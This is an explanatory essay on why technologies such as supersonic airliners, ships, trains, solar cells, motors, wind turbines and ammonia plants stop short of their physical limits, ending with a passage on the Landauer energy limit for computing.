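Protests against sonic booms began long before Concorde carried passengers. The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft sound like thunder to people on the ground all along its route. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026).

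Both sides could cite the results. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 damage claims. At the end of the trial, 73% of surveyed residents still said they could live with eight booms a day, down from 91% earlier. The share who felt more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%.

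Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States. The ban closed the busy routes between the American coasts and left Concorde mainly with ocean crossings. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but only the state-owned British Airways and Air France put it into service, with 14 aircraft between them.

The order of events suggests that fuel prices were not the original cause. Pan Am and TWA, the most important American customers, gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973. The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect that April, and the oil embargo that multiplied fuel prices began in October. The airlines could have anticipated the ban, which the FAA had proposed in 1970, but not the embargo. Subsonic airliners had also settled at Mach 0.8 to 0.85 while fuel was still cheap. Convair tried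 to sell a slightly faster jet, the 990, in the early 1960s, but built only 37.

The small market also meant that development costs were spread over few aircraft. A programme that costs $10 billion adds $10 million to the price of each aircraft if the manufacturer sells 1,000, but about $700 million if it sells 14. Higher aircraft prices lead to higher fares, which reduce the number of passengers further. British Airways earned operating profits from Concorde for much of the 1980s and 1990s, but only after the British government had written off the cost of developing and building the aircraft. Some travellers were clearly willing to pay enough to cover the fuel and crew, but there were too few of them to cover the cost of developing a new design.

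In 2001 Boeing announced the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner for 200 to 250 passengers that would cruise at up to Mach 0.98. It would not have caused a sonic boom, so no ban applied to it, and it could have served existing long-distance routes. Boeing expected it to burn about as much fuel per passenger as the airliners then in service. But airlines preferred to use the new materials and engines to save 20% on fuel at the usual speed. Boeing cancelled the Sonic Cruiser in December 2002 and developed the 787 instead.

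Fuel prices alone don't justify that choice. At Mach 0.97, the Sonic Cruiser would have saved about 45 minutes across the Atlantic. If an older airliner burned 135 kilograms of fuel per seat, a 20% reduction saved about 27 kilograms, worth about $6 at 2002 prices. Passengers who valued their time at more than $8 an hour would have been better off with the faster plane.

Airlines could not count on charging more for saving those 45 minutes. Passengers compare fares more readily than flight times, and a shorter flight doesn't always let an aircraft fit in another trip that day. Air travel had also slumped after the attacks of September 2001, so airlines wanted to cut costs. An economic optimum depends on what the buyer can earn from an improvement, which may be much less than what the improvement is worth to passengers.

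The usual claim that airliners stopped getting faster for economic reasons is therefore mostly right, but it omits that the law closed the largest market for supersonic flight and that physics made the economics unusually unfavorable. Drag rises so steeply near Mach 1 that manufacturers couldn't reach supersonic speeds through a series of small, profitable steps. They had to develop a different kind of aircraft before they knew whether enough people would pay to fly in it.

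### The supersonic revival

The American company Boom Supersonic is developing Overture, an airliner that would cruise at Mach 1.7. Its small demonstrator, the XB-1, first broke the sound barrier in January 2025. In February it flew supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, using a technique called Mach cutoff.

The technique works because air is warmer near the ground, so sound travels faster there. This bends a descending shock wave back upwards. The wave turns before reaching the ground only if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. Sound moves at about 340 metres per second at the ground and 295 at cruising height, so in still air the limit is roughly Mach 1.15. Wind and temperature can raise or lower this limit.

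At Mach 1.15, a flight from New York to Los Angeles would spend about 70 minutes less in cruise than at Mach 0.85. Mach 1.7 would save more than two hours, but the sonic boom would reach the ground. Mach 1.15 is inefficient, because the drag coefficient is near its peak just above Mach 1. Concorde used its afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, to accelerate through this range quickly.

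NASA's X-59 instead has a long, thin shape that keeps the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a thump rather than a bang. Aerospace America compares the expected sound to a car door shutting about six metres away. The X-59 first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026, reaching Mach 1.1 (NASA, 2026). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53, according to AVweb's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*. NASA took over the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November. NASA plans to measure the sound over California, then fly the aircraft over several communities and ask residents what they think of the sound.

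In July 2026, following a presidential order of June 2025, the FAA published a proposal to replace the 1973 ban. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026) would allow civil aircraft to exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure jump at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science gives Concorde's boom as 0.014 pounds per square inch, or about 2 pounds per square foot, which is 18 times the proposed limit.

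Flights using Mach cutoff can meet the limit because they leave only a faint rumble on the ground. The limit would still bar an aircraft with a softened boom like the X-59's if the boom's pressure exceeded 0.11, because the FAA wants more research first. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, doesn't expect to finish its own standard for such aircraft until 2031.

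Researchers disagree about whether pressure is the right thing to measure. William Crossley of Purdue University told Aerospace America that a simple pressure level can't show how annoying a flight will be, because people hear some frequencies better than others. Victor Sparrow of Pennsylvania State University thinks the proposed limit will probably protect the public until better data are available.

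The FAA aims to finish this rule, and another on noise at take-off and landing, by mid-2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to remove its barriers to overland supersonic flight within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July (National Law Review, 2026).

A change in the law wouldn't reduce the fuel bill. *Environmental limits on supersonic aircraft in 2035*, a 2022 working paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), estimates that new supersonic designs would burn seven to nine times as much fuel per seat-kilometre as subsonic aircraft. If they ran on e-kerosene, a synthetic fuel made with electricity, their fuel would cost 25 times as much as ordinary kerosene for a subsonic aircraft. For New York to London, the ICCT gives a lower range of three to six times the emissions per passenger of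 an Airbus A321LR, depending on the seating. A science group at ICAO expects supersonic aircraft to emit more than three times as much carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre as subsonic aircraft.

Boom Supersonic replies that the ICCT compares business-class seats on a supersonic aircraft with a subsonic cabin that is mostly economy class, and that it used notional aircraft instead of Boom's own design data. Boom estimates that a seat on Overture uses two to three times as much fuel as a premium subsonic seat. Concorde's sixfold disadvantage shrinks to about twofold against a business-class seat, so seating can explain much of the disagreement. Boom's comparison is fair for travellers who would otherwise fly business class, but the ICCT's is more useful for an airline deciding how many people to carry across the Atlantic on a given amount of fuel.

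The market is still uncertain. Overture's planned range is roughly 4,000 nautical miles (7,400 kilometres). One Mile at a Time's *Boom CEO Makes Business Case For Supersonic Travel (It's A Stretch)* points out that this is too short for almost any non-stop Pacific crossing. Speed would save the most time on those routes. Established engine manufacturers declined to supply an engine, so Boom is building its own. Kardoudi reports that Boom ran the engine's prototype core on 21 November 2026. Boom also plans to use the core in gas turbines that power AI data centres, which gives it a second way to recover the development cost.

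### Ships that slowed down

Ships have become slower. In 1952 the liner *United States* crossed the Atlantic at an average of 35.6 knots, a record for a passenger liner. The shipping company Sea-Land introduced container ships capable of 33 knots in 1972, but higher oil prices made them too expensive to run, and the US Navy bought them in the early 1980s. In the 2000s large container ships typically cruised at 24 or 25 knots. After fuel prices rose and trade slumped in 2008 and 2009, many slowed to below 20 knots.

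The drag on a ship grows roughly with the square of its speed. Power is drag times speed, so the power needed grows roughly with the cube. A ship that sails 10% slower needs about 27% less power (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), but the voyage takes 11% longer, so it saves about 19% of the fuel per trip. The owner also needs 11% more ships to carry the same cargo each year, but this cost little in 2009, when many ships were idle.

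Suppose a ship's fuel costs kv³ per day at speed v, and everything else costs c per day. The cost of each unit of distance is then proportional to

c/v + kv²

A ship's cost per mile is lowest when its daily fuel bill is half its other daily costs. A large container ship might burn 100 tonnes a day at 20 knots, which costs $50,000 at $500 per tonne. If its other costs are $60,000 a day, the cheapest speed is about 17 knots. If the price of fuel doubles, the cheapest speed falls to about 13 knots. High freight rates raise the best speed, because a faster ship can carry more paying cargo each year.

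Ships have a rough equivalent of the drag rise near Mach 1. A moving hull makes waves, and faster ships make longer ones. When the wave is as long as the hull, the ship is in effect climbing its own bow wave, and drag rises steeply. For a hull 400 metres long, this happens at about 49 knots. Container ships at 18 knots are far below that speed, while airliners cruise close to the speed at which their drag rises. Shipowners choose slower speeds because most cargo loses little value from a few extra days at sea.

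### Trains and their records

Trains run well below their record speeds, but unlike airliners they have become faster. Japan's first high-speed line opened in 1964 with a top speed of 210 km/h. In service, French trains now reach 320 km/h and Chinese trains 350 km/h. A French train reached 574.8 km/h in 2007, and a Japanese magnetic-levitation train, which floats above its track, reached 603 km/h in 2015.

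To set the French record, engineers shortened the train, fitted larger wheels, and raised the voltage and tension of the overhead wire. At 575 km/h a train meets about 3.2 times as much air resistance as at 320 km/h, so it needs about 3.2 times as much energy per kilometre and 5.8 times the power.

Electricity is too cheap to explain why operators don't run trains at such speeds. A high-speed train might use 12 kilowatt-hours per seat over 400 kilometres at 320 km/h. Raising the speed to 575 km/h would add about 27 kilowatt-hours, or around $3 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would save 33 minutes if the train never had to slow down. That works out to about $6 per hour saved, which most passengers would pay.

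The track and the noise for people living nearby are bigger obstacles. Curves would need a radius 3.2 times as large to keep the sideways force on passengers the same, which means more tunnels and bridges in hilly country. Braking distances would grow by the same factor. Noise from the airflow rises with roughly the sixth power of speed, so it would increase by about 15 dB. Wheels, rails and overhead wires would also wear faster.

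China lowered and later raised its train speeds without changing the technology. It cut the top speed on its fastest lines from 350 to 300 km/h in 2011, amid concerns about safety and cost, and began restoring 350 km/h in 2017. Its next high-speed train, the CR450, is meant to carry passengers at 400 km/h.

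## Why some fields reached their limits and others stopped

Heavy users of fuel will pay more for efficiency than light users, which partly explains the efficiency gap between gas plants and car engines. A simple model illustrates how large this effect can be, though its costs are invented and it doesn't describe any real market.

### A cost model

Suppose a buyer can choose the efficiency e of an engine whose physical bound is m. The fuel costs F/e over the engine's life, where F is what the fuel would cost if none of its energy went to waste. The equipment costs A/(m − e), which rises without limit as e approaches m. The total is

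F/e + A/(m − e)

1. A slightly higher efficiency cuts the fuel bill at the rate F/e² and raises the equipment cost at the rate A/(m − e)².
2. The total is lowest where these two rates are equal, which means that (m − e)/e = √(A/F).
3. Solving for e gives

e = m / (1 + √(A/F))

The table uses m = 0.85 and A = 0.05. The heavy user has F = 1 and the light user has F = 0.05.

| Efficiency | Equipment cost | Total for the heavy user | Total for the light user |
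|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | 0.12 | 2.47 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.87 | 0.28 |
| 69.5% | 0.32 | 1.76 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 84% | 5.00 | 6.19 | 5.06 |

The heavy user does best with an engine about 69% efficient and the light user with one at 42.5%, although both can buy the same engines. The gap, meaning the ratio of the bound to the best choice, is 1 + √(A/F), or 1.22 for the heavy user and 2 for the light one. Because the gap depends on the square root of F, the heavy user's fuel bill would have to be 500 times as large to justify a gap of 1.01.

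Lowering A has the same effect as raising F. If the equipment cost is mostly design work, many buyers can share it. A hundred light users who split the cost of one design would each have an A of 0.0005, and their best gap would fall from 2 to 1.1. Buyers can't share the cost of a turbine blade this way, because every engine needs its own.

The model fails when the law rules out the cheapest choice, as the American ban on overland supersonic flight did. It also assumes buyers can move along a smooth curve in small steps, which the makers of supersonic airliners could not do. The model can't predict discoveries, which change A or m. If a new alloy cut A to a quarter of its value, the light user's best efficiency would rise from 42.5% to 57% even if the price of fuel stayed the same. The model also assumes that whoever chooses the engine pays for the fuel.

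### Six possible explanations

The histories of codes, communication links, engines and vehicles suggest six reasons why a gap closes or stays open:

- Value of the last gain: gaps should be small where buyers still earn a lot from each remaining per cent.
- Steepness of cost: gaps should stay open where the price of improvement climbs long before the bound.
- Design or material: a field should get closer if the remedy is a design that anyone can copy, and less close if a factory has to make a difficult material for every unit.
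- Another quantity: engineers should stop improving one measure if they can serve buyers better by improving a different one.
- Other bottlenecks: gaps should persist where something else, such as breakdowns or time spent at airports, limits the benefit.
- Harm to third parties: gaps should persist where closing them would disturb or endanger people who are not customers.

Solar cells, electric motors, wind turbines and ammonia plants are a better test of these six explanations than the cases the explanations were drawn from, which they would be expected to fit.

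### Solar cells

A solar cell can use a photon only if the photon has enough energy to free an electron in the cell's semiconductor. This minimum is the material's band gap, measured in electronvolts (eV). Photons with less energy pass through, and any energy above the band gap becomes heat. A green photon carries about 2.3 eV and silicon's band gap is 1.12 eV, so a silicon cell can convert at most half of that photon's energy into electricity.

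*Photovoltaic materials*, by Polman, Knight and colleagues, reports that about 45% of the power in sunlight remains after these two losses if the band gap is between 1.1 and 1.4 eV. A cell must also emit some light, as any body in balance with its surroundings does, and this lowers its voltage. William Shockley and Hans Queisser first derived the resulting limit in 1961. It is 33.7% for the best possible band gap and 33.3% for silicon. Electrons in silicon also lose energy by passing it to one another, so the paradigm limit for silicon cells is 29.4%.

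The best silicon cell has an efficiency of 28.1%, and the best full-sized silicon module 26.4%, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). Silicon's own limit is only 1.05 times the cell's efficiency. Commercial modules are slightly less efficient than the record module. The first with 25% efficiency appeared in April 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *TOP SOLAR MODULES Listing* (2026), and the Chinese manufacturer LONGi has since launched one at 25.2%.

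Sunlight is free, so the last gains in solar efficiency save money on the rest of the plant instead of on fuel. Polman and colleagues attribute about half the cost of solar power to items other than the cell and module, such as mounting frames, cables and labour. Suppose modules cost $50 per square metre and installing them costs another $50. Replacing 24% modules with 25% ones gives 4% more power from the same area, so the whole installation can cost about $4 more per square metre without raising the cost per unit of power. That makes the better module worth 8% more, although it produces only 4% more power. *Photovoltaics Reaching for the Shockley–Queisser Limit* (Ehrler, Alarcón-Lladó and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument, that the cell is such a small part of the system's cost that higher efficiency cuts the price of electricity almost in proportion. This reasoning slightly overstates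 the benefit, because the cost of some equipment, such as inverters, grows with power instead of area.

Manufacturers also worked to cut prices, because buyers care about them, and solar module prices fell by around 90% in the 2010s. Efficiency kept rising at the same time, since a more efficient module spreads the cost of glass and frames over more power. The two goals mostly supported each other, unlike speed and fuel economy in an airliner.

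Perovskites, a newer family of semiconductors, show how difficult a material can be to scale up. A perovskite cell has reached 28.0% efficiency, almost the same as silicon, but its area is only 0.05 square centimetres. pv magazine reports 19.3% for a perovskite module of 0.72 square metres. Perovskite therefore loses almost a third of its efficiency between the best cell and a large module, while silicon loses about 6%. Researchers can publish the recipe for a good cell, but factories still have to deposit an even layer over a large area.

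Silicon solar cells also had a long pause. An efficiency record of 25.0% from 1998 stood for well over a decade before Polman and colleagues reported cells with 25.1% and 25.6%. Progress resumed when researchers reduced the energy that electrons lose at the cell's surfaces and metal contacts. The newest record cells have all their contacts on the back, where they cast no shadow. Someone who looked only at the records from 1998 to 2010 could easily have mistaken the pause for a limit.

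The 33.7% limit applies to solar cells with a single band gap, but tandem cells have more than one. In the leading design, a perovskite layer on top absorbs the more energetic photons and lets the rest through to silicon underneath, so less energy is lost as heat. LONGi's latest tandem cell reached 35.5%, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*. That exceeds the single-gap limit, while the limit for two layers is about 45%. Large tandem modules are still at 29.4%, and nobody yet knows how well they will last through decades outdoors.

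### Electric motors

An electric motor has no Carnot limit because electricity can in principle turn entirely into motion. Real motors lose energy to the resistance of their copper windings, the repeated magnetising of their iron, and friction.

In May 2025, the engineering company ABB announced that it had measured 99.13% efficiency in a 56-megawatt motor it built for a steel plant in India, beating the previous record of 99.05% from 2017 (Control Global, *ABB motor sets new world record by achieving 99.13% energy efficiency*, 2025). Both figures exceed the technical limit of about 98% that Paoli and Cullen gave for industrial motors, probably because very large motors lose a smaller share of their energy.

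ABB's standard design for the same job is 98.64% efficient. The company says the better motor will save 61 gigawatt-hours and $5.9 million over 25 years. The energy figure is right if the motor runs almost continuously. ABB also says the extra cost will pay for itself in a little over three months, which implies a price difference of roughly $60,000. If the motor ran only 300 hours a year, like a car engine, recovering the extra cost would take more than seven years. The savings and payback claims come from the seller, but the saving would still be large if the extra cost were several times higher.

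Small motors strongly support the idea that the value of the remaining gain affects whether a field reaches its limit. The cheapest fans use a simple type of motor that turns less than a third of its electricity into motion. Their makers know how to build better ones, and the physical limit is still 100%. But a 30-watt fan that runs for 500 hours a year uses about $2 of electricity, so even a perfect motor would save very little.

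The steel plant's motor also shows two weaknesses in the cost model. First, if the equipment cost followed A/(m − e) with m at 100%, ABB's figures would make 99.9% the best efficiency for the buyer, yet nobody sells such a motor. Costs must rise much more steeply just above 99%, as they would near a paradigm limit set by copper and iron. Second, few buyers should want the standard motor if a better one pays for itself in three months, but ABB puts the average efficiency for this type at only 98.2 to 98.5%. Perhaps the people who order motors have a budget for equipment and don't pay the electricity bill. ABB also says that efficiency standards largely don't cover motors above 3 megawatts.

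### Wind turbines

A wind turbine can't take all the energy from the wind, because the air behind it would stop and block the air that follows. In 1920, the German physicist Albert Betz calculated how much a turbine should slow the wind to capture the most energy. If the wind has slowed by a fraction a of its original speed when it reaches the rotor, it slows by the same amount again behind the rotor.

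1. The flow of air through the rotor is proportional to 1 − a.
2. Each kilogram of air gives up a share of its energy equal to 1 − (1 − 2a)², or 4a(1 − a).
3. The share of the wind's power that the rotor captures is the product of the two:

4a(1 − a)²

A wind turbine's rotor can capture at most 16/27, or 59.3%, of the power in the wind, and it reaches this limit when it slows the wind passing through it by one third. Large modern rotors capture about 50% at the wind speeds that suit them, and turbines deliver about 45 to 48% as electricity. The shortfall from the limit comes mainly from drag on the blades, swirling air behind the rotor, and losses in the generator.

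Designers could make turbines capture a little more of the wind's energy, but longer blades increase output far more. A rotor that reached the Betz limit would produce only about a quarter more than the best present ones of the same size. Commercial turbines of the early 1980s had rotors about 15 metres across, and the largest offshore ones now exceed 230 metres, so they sweep more than 200 times the area.

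It can even make sense to move further from the limit in order to use longer blades. The force pushing the rotor backwards is proportional to 4a(1 − a). If a falls from one third to one quarter, the rotor captures 5% less of the wind's power, but the force falls by 16%. A designer can then make the blades 6% longer without increasing the bending load at their roots. The larger rotor produces about 6% more electricity, even though it is less efficient.

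Wind turbines are also designed to let some energy go uncaptured. A turbine that reaches full power at 11 metres per second turns its blades in stronger winds to shed the excess. Wind at 15 metres per second carries 2.5 times as much power as wind at 11, so a turbine that captures 45% of the power at 11 metres per second captures only 18% at 15. A bigger generator could use more, but at most sites winds that strong are too rare to justify the cost.

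Harm to third parties affects wind turbines less than it affects airliners. On land, designers usually limit blade tips to about 80 metres per second because noise grows with roughly the fifth power of tip speed. Slower blades need heavier gearboxes for the same power, which raises the machine's cost more than it lowers its efficiency. Neighbours' objections more often affect where companies can build turbines and how tall the turbines can be.

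### Ammonia synthesis

Factories make ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser, from nitrogen in the air and hydrogen that usually comes from natural gas. Even a perfect plant needs about 21 gigajoules of gas per tonne of ammonia, because most of the gas's energy ends up in the ammonia. Early plants ran on coal and used around 100 gigajoules per tonne. The best gas plants now use about 28, or 1.33 times the minimum.

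Ammonia synthesis once seemed to face a stricter limit. The reaction stops at equilibrium, when the mixture contains only about 10% ammonia at 100 atmospheres and 500 °C. At 400 °C the share would be about 25%, but the reaction is slow unless the catalyst is very good. Before the First World War, Fritz Haber and the chemical company BASF got around this limit by cooling the gas so that the ammonia condensed, then sending the remaining nitrogen and hydrogen through the reactor again. Equilibrium still limits how much gas each pass can convert, but repeated passes can convert nearly all of it. If each pass converts 20% of the remaining gas, 20 passes convert about 99%.

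Ammonia producers have strong reasons to save fuel. Gas is usually the largest part of their costs, and the plants run day and night. If gas costs $5 per gigajoule, a plant that makes a million tonnes of ammonia a year saves $5 million a year for each gigajoule it cuts per tonne.

BASF tested thousands of substances to find an iron catalyst for making ammonia. Most plants still use a close relative of it, so better materials explain only a small part of the later progress. Engineers saved most of the energy by replacing coal with gas and by using heat from one part of the plant to drive compressors in another. Other companies could copy these designs, but only when they built or rebuilt a plant. Ammonia plants last for decades, and the average one uses at least a quarter more energy than the best.

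### The gaps that remain

The table brings these cases together. The gap compares the bound with the best product sold.

| Technology | Bound | Best laboratory or test value | Best product sold | Gap | Main cause of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar module | 29.4% for silicon | 28.1% cell, 26.4% module (2026) | 25.2% (2026) | 1.17 | Losses at contacts, edges and wiring |
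| Perovskite-silicon tandem | about 45% | 35.5% cell, 29.4% large module (2026) | Small volumes so far | – | Uneven layers over large areas, doubts about lifetime |
| Very large electric motor | 100% | 99.13% (2025) | 99.13% (2025) | 1.01 | Resistance, magnetising of iron, friction |
| Wind turbine | 59.3% | about 50% at the rotor | 45–48% as electricity | 1.24–1.32 | Blade drag and swirl, longer blades pay better |
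| Ammonia from natural gas | 21 GJ per tonne | No comparable figure | about 28 GJ per tonne | 1.33 | Heat lost in making hydrogen, power for compressors |

Of the explanations tested, the value of the last gain fits the evidence best. The most convincing evidence is the comparison between large and small motors, where the gap ranges from 1.01 to more than 3 even though the bound and the available knowledge are the same. But buyers can ignore a gain that would pay for itself within months, as the case of the standard steel-plant motor shows.

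The distinction between designs and materials explains less well why some fields reached their limits and others stopped. Silicon is a material that factories must purify and process for every cell, yet it has come within 5% of its limit. Materials seem to delay progress more than they prevent it. Silicon cells had reached 25.6% efficiency in the laboratory by 2016, but modules with 25% efficiency took another ten years to reach the market.

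Wind turbines support the idea that engineers switch to improving another quantity, but solar cells show that this happens only if the two goals compete. The explanation based on steep costs is hard to test fairly, because people often infer that costs were steep from the fact that progress stopped. None of the four technologies faced anything like the supersonic ban, so they provide little evidence of how strongly harm to third parties can hold a field back. Four cases are also too few to separate six explanations, particularly when several apply at once.

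### Selection bias

Fields with a famous limit may not be typical. A limit is easiest to calculate when a system has few parts and one clear measure of performance, and such systems are also easier to improve. A list of well-known limits is therefore likely to include too many fields that came close to them. The four test cases have the same problem, because each has a well-known limit.

Solar materials allow a partial check, since the Shockley-Queisser calculation applies to all of them. In 2016, Polman and colleagues compared record cells from 16 materials and designs. Only single-crystal silicon and two gallium compounds exceeded 75% of their limits. Another group, which then included perovskites, reached between 50% and 75%, and several others, including organic and quantum-dot cells, were below 50%. Solar power looks close to its limit today partly because the market settled on silicon,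 one of the materials that came closest.

Indium phosphide has an almost ideal band gap for solar cells, at 1.35 eV, but its record efficiency was only 22.1%. Although its limit was known precisely, researchers had done little work on it for a decade because indium was scarce and gallium arsenide already worked better.

Household freezers are another exception. By Carnot's reasoning, a freezer at −18 °C in a kitchen at 22 °C could remove at most 6.4 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, while ordinary compressors remove about 1.5 to 2. The bound is nearly two centuries old and easy to calculate, yet the gap is still a factor of three or four. Makers cut electricity use substantially with better insulation, which reduces the heat the compressor has to remove.

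The size of a gap also depends on which limit an author chooses. The best silicon cell falls short of silicon's own limit by a factor of 1.05, of the limit for any single material by 1.2, and of the 67% limit for solar cells in ordinary sunlight by 2.4. People who want to show that a field has matured will tend to choose the first figure. A fairer survey would pick technologies by sales or energy use and settle on one type of limit before measuring the gaps.

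### Forecasting with S-curves

Management writers often describe progress as an S-curve, with a slow start, a period of fast improvement and a final slowdown near a limit. The most common version is the logistic curve. If performance is P and the ceiling is L, the growth rate at any moment is

k(1 − P/L)

where k is the initial rate. The ceiling has little effect until performance gets close to it. Suppose a technology starts out improving by 20% a year. At a tenth of its ceiling it improves by 18%, and at a hundredth of its ceiling by 19.8%. Real progress is too irregular for anyone to detect that difference reliably, so early data say little about where the ceiling is.

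*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested how well such curves predict. It used the best commercial performance of 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, batteries, printers and computer memory. It fitted each model without the final five years of data, then compared the model's forecasts with the actual results.

| Forecast | Median error |
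|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 12% |
| Logistic S-curve | 8% |
| No change at all | 6% |
| Sudden steps separated by waits | 5% |

The logistic curve did worse than the assumption that nothing would improve. The errors seem to be measured in the logarithm of performance, so the errors in performance itself were larger. The best forecasts came from a model that predicts long pauses and sudden jumps, and estimates their size and timing partly from other technologies. The researchers designed this model themselves, so its narrow lead deserves some caution, but they had no such stake in the logistic curve's poor result.

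Sood and colleagues also ran versions of their models that included market factors, such as the number of competing technologies, but this didn't solve the problem. All of them were badly wrong about LEDs, where the logistic curve's error was more than four times its median error.

The S-curves in this study had ceilings estimated from past data. A physical bound could supply a better ceiling, and American steam plants give a rough idea of how much it would help. Edison's 1882 plant was 2.5% efficient, and the best plants of about 1960 reached 40%. A logistic curve through these two points gives an efficiency of 54% for 1985 if its ceiling is the Carnot limit of 64.6%, and 46% if its ceiling is Gordon's practical limit of 48%. New American plants in the mid-1980s averaged 32%. Plants in other countries later passed 45%, so the forecast with the lower ceiling would have been roughly right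 about the level but wrong about the date and the country.

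## How far computing is from its energy limits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat, now called the Landauer limit, whenever it discards information. Current chips use millions of times more energy than the Landauer limit for each arithmetic operation. Improving current types of transistor could probably reduce this energy use by a factor of only a few hundred.

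### Landauer's argument

Landauer's argument rests on the same rule as Carnot's, that the total entropy of everything involved never falls.

1. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, which contribute k ln 2 to its entropy. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Only one possible state remains, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2.
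3. The surroundings must gain at least as much entropy. At an absolute temperature T, this takes heat of at least

kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. This limit applies only if nothing else records the bit. A computer with a second copy can use it to reset the memory cell without losing information.

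Ordinary logic constantly discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) counts this as one lost bit, because four possible inputs become two possible outputs.

Cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, erasing a bit can release about a quarter as much heat as at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. But a refrigerator has to move that heat into the room, and Carnot's limit on refrigerator efficiency means the work this takes brings the total back to at least kT ln 2 at room temperature.

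Researchers in France and Germany tested the limit in 2012 with a glass bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser held the bead in a trap with two hollows, so the bead's position stored one bit. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the hollows, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's motion to calculate the heat released. As the cycles lengthened to tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2. In 2014 a Canadian group reported a more precise test, which found 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for very slow erasure, compared with the 0.69 kT given by Landauer's formula.

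The physicist Jess Riedel describes such experiments as very special-purpose computers (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). A transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds, more than a hundred billion times faster than the slow cycles in the bead experiment.

### Why radio receivers get closer than logic

The minimum energy a radio receiver needs per bit is also kT ln 2. Thermal noise has a power of kT per hertz, and by Shannon's theory the signal energy per bit must be at least ln 2 times that, even with unlimited bandwidth. The code on the Voyager probes needed about 2.4 times this minimum, and the record code of 2001 needed about 1.5 times the minimum.

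A transistor in Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, uses roughly 17,000 times kT ln 2 each time it switches. The chip draws 700 watts, runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second and has 80 billion transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in each cycle.

The radio figure counts only the energy that reaches the receiver. Codes also need decoding logic to get close to Shannon's limit, and a decoder that draws 200 milliwatts at 4 gigabits per second uses about 17 billion times Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 for each bit.

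A receiver can use such faint signals because it doesn't have to get every pulse right. It decodes thousands of pulses together and uses the code to correct errors. A logic gate, however, has to give the right output by itself within a fraction of a nanosecond. Adding a decoder to every gate would not help, because each decoder would contain many more gates.

Reliable logic needs a high energy barrier between 0 and 1. Random thermal motion pushes a bit over a barrier of energy E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). The H100's transistors switch about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second, so limiting errors to one a month requires a barrier of 59 kT, or 85 times the Landauer limit. Ordinary chips lose this energy because they drain each stored charge to ground when a bit changes, but the laws of physics don't require that loss.

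### The limit for present transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how energy-efficient CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all present chips, could become. They consider operations on 4-bit numbers, because shorter numbers take less energy to process and some AI models can use them. They assume that chips will keep losing the energy stored in transistors and wires, so their result is a paradigm limit.

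The estimate has five steps.

1. **Energy per switch.** Ho and colleagues start from the Landauer limit and add one or two orders of magnitude for reliability. Their final range is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They give kT ln 2 as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is actually the value of kT, but the error is small compared with this range.
2. **Switches per operation.** A simple 4-bit multiplier has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which take 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 for a well-optimised circuit. If a tenth of them switch each time, an operation needs 30 switches. At the other extreme, all 300 switch, and control circuits and other overheads raise the total tenfold, to 3,000.
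3. **Wires.** Each switch also charges a short wire. A wire's capacitance, the charge it takes per volt, depends mainly on its length. It has stayed near 200 picofarads per metre since at least 2007, and Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold improvement at most. The average wire in an H100 is about 240 nanometres long for each transistor, which smaller transistors might shorten to between 12.5 and 190.
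4. **Voltage.** The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, which is about 0.7 volts today. Transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but slow switching at low voltage gives current more time to leak. Some circuit studies found the lowest total energy at about 0.2 volts. Ho and colleagues use a range of 0.1 to 0.6.
5. **Simulation.** A computer repeatedly picks a value for each quantity from its range, treating each factor of ten as equally likely. It then calculates the energy per operation, which is

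Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches, C the capacitance per metre, L the wire length and V the voltage. The last column of the table gives the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
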